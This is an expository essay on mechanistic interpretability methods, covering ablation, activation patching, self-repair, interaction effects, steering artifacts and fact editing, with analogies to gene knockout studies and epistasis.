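When either of two features is enough to produce a behavior, a researcher who only ablates features one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A researcher who only adds features one at a time will make the same mistake when the behavior requires both. Patching in both directions avoids these errors.

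*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases in which any one of several causes is enough to produce an effect. In these cases, it is easy to find several incompatible explanations for one behavior, each of which passes its own test. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

The same thing happens with the two genes near FTO. Mice missing only Irx3 or only Irx5 have normal limbs, but Bjune and colleagues cite work showing that mice missing both have abnormal limbs and skeletons. *Irx3 and Irx5* likewise concludes that the two genes have overlapping functions.

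Some parts of a network may start doing a job only after the parts that normally do it are removed. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small predicts who receives something in a story. They identified a few attention heads that copy the right name into the answer. Removing these heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads took over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar self-repair in a larger model in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

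Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair is common but imperfect and its strength varies greatly between prompts. Some of it is a side effect of how a model rescales its activations, so self-repair doesn't necessarily come from a dedicated backup. Redundancy may also partly explain why Kendiukhov found that removing the best-matching attention heads in Geneformer made little difference.

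Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one variant depends on another. For ablations, researchers can measure such an interaction as

$$\text{interaction} = \text{effect}_{AB} - (\text{effect}_A + \text{effect}_B)$$

If a model lies in 40% of transcripts, ablating A might lower this to 38%, ablating B to 39%, and ablating both to 5%. The separate effects add up to 3 percentage points, but ablating both lowers the rate by 35, so the interaction accounts for the other 32.

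Yeast shows how common interactions between genes can be. Most of its roughly 6,000 genes aren't essential on their own in the laboratory. In 2016, Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported results from more than 23 million yeast strains, each with changes to two genes, and found almost a million interactions. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, too many to test with long transcripts, but a short list of 100 features has only 4,950. Ablating the whole list at once is an even faster first check of whether the features matter together.

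### Effects that exist only in the experiment

Backups can hide a real cause, but an intervention can also create an effect that never occurs in normal use. Steering does this when it pushes a feature far outside its usual range. If a feature never exceeds 8 on real text and researchers add 40, they learn what the model does in a state it would never reach by itself. Knockout studies of IRX3 have a similar problem, because they remove the gene completely, while the risk version of rs1421085 only makes it about twice as active in some cells, early in their development. When steering, researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the feature within the range it reaches on real prompts.

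Patching can create artificial effects even when every saved value comes from a real prompt. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda explained how in 2023. Suppose a layer's activations include two directions. The first has a value of 1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1 on the Colosseum prompt, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. This puts the Eiffel Tower prompt at (1, 0) and the Colosseum prompt at (−1, 0).

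Now researchers patch along the diagonal between the two directions. They change the Colosseum prompt's position on the diagonal to match the Eiffel Tower's, which means adding (1, 1):

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second direction now has a value of 1, which it never has on either prompt, and the model's answer changes. One part of the diagonal only correlates with the city, and the other normally does nothing, but the researchers might wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal to represent the city.

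Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in real models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it can include explanations that most researchers would accept. They also blamed the way Makelov's team had trained and tested the directions. Under either view, researchers can check a successful patch by splitting its direction into the part that varies between ordinary prompts and the part that affects the output. If these are different parts, the patch has probably opened a new pathway instead of using the model's own.

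### Where a fact is and where editing works

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to find where a model recalls facts. They scrambled the name in a prompt, restored the activations one place at a time and checked which restorations brought back the right answer. The middle layers mattered most, so they edited the weights there to replace a fact, and the model began to give the new one. The edit seemed to work because they had found where the model stored the fact.

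Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 by editing the same facts at many different layers. The patching results for a fact barely predicted which layer was best for editing it. Edits often worked well in layers where patching had shown little sign of the fact. The researchers then tried several other kinds of edit designed to match the patching experiment more closely. Only one showed a clear relationship between patching results and editing success, and even for that one, the choice of layer mattered much more than the patching result.

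These findings are compatible because patching identifies activity that carries a fact in the unedited model, while an edit only has to change what later layers receive, which it can often do from several places. Similarly, Casgevy works without changing the faulty hemoglobin gene.

Later work suggests that successful edits are even weaker evidence of location. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch described a case where edits to the selected attention heads worked well, but the best possible edits to random heads also worked, and could be as effective as retraining the whole model.

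Where an edit is made can still affect how well it lasts. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to edit to make it forget facts. Some edits targeted the parts that look facts up, which they identified by studying the mechanism. After these edits, the facts were harder to recover by rephrasing the question or retraining the model than after edits to parts chosen by their effect on the output. This is a good reason to study the mechanism when removing dangerous knowledge from a model, even if a simpler edit passes the first test.

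### What experiments can settle

Experiments are the biggest advantage interpretability researchers have over geneticists. They can run a model on the same prompt with and without a change to a feature, and repeat the test on thousands of prompts. They therefore have little need for Mendelian randomization, though its third assumption is still worth checking, which here means that the change affects the model's behavior only through the feature being tested.

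But researchers studying networks can repeat the mistake made with FTO. Changing that gene changed the weight of mice, although the obesity variants probably work through other genes. Similarly, steering shows only that a feature *can* change a behavior. To show that it normally does, researchers should check that the effect appears within the feature's usual range and that restoring the feature's ordinary value from a matched run also changes the behavior. If ablating the feature does nothing, they should ablate it together with the other leading candidates before ruling it out.
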